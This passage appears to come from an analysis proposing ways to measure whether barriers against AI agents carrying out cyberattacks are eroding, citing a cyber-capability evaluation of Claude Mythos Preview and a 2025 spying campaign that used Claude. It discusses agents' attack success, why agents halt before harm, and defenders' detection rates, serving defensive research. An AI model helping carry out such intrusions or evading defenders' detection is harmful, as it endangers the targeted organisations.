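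The most direct way to detect friction losing its effect would be to measure how often agents complete long chains of harmless steps that resemble dangerous ones, in messy surroundings and over repeated runs. Existing security tests measure only part of this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Such tests can estimate p but not d. The evaluation also reports that Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI allowed it more compute, so a test that allows little compute may underestimate p.

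Defenders could estimate d by staging harmless intrusions without telling the staff on duty, then recording how many the staff notice and how quickly. Developers could also track why their agents stop before causing harm, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. A falling attack rate is reassuring if agents increasingly refuse for moral reasons in situations they believe are real, but much less so if they give up mainly because account registration failed.

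Investigators of misuse could record how many decisions people had to make in each attack and how much of the agent's work they had to check. In the 2025 spying campaign, people made only a few decisions per attack but had to verify what Claude told them. If later campaigns succeed without that checking, one of the main obstacles Anthropic identified will be gone.
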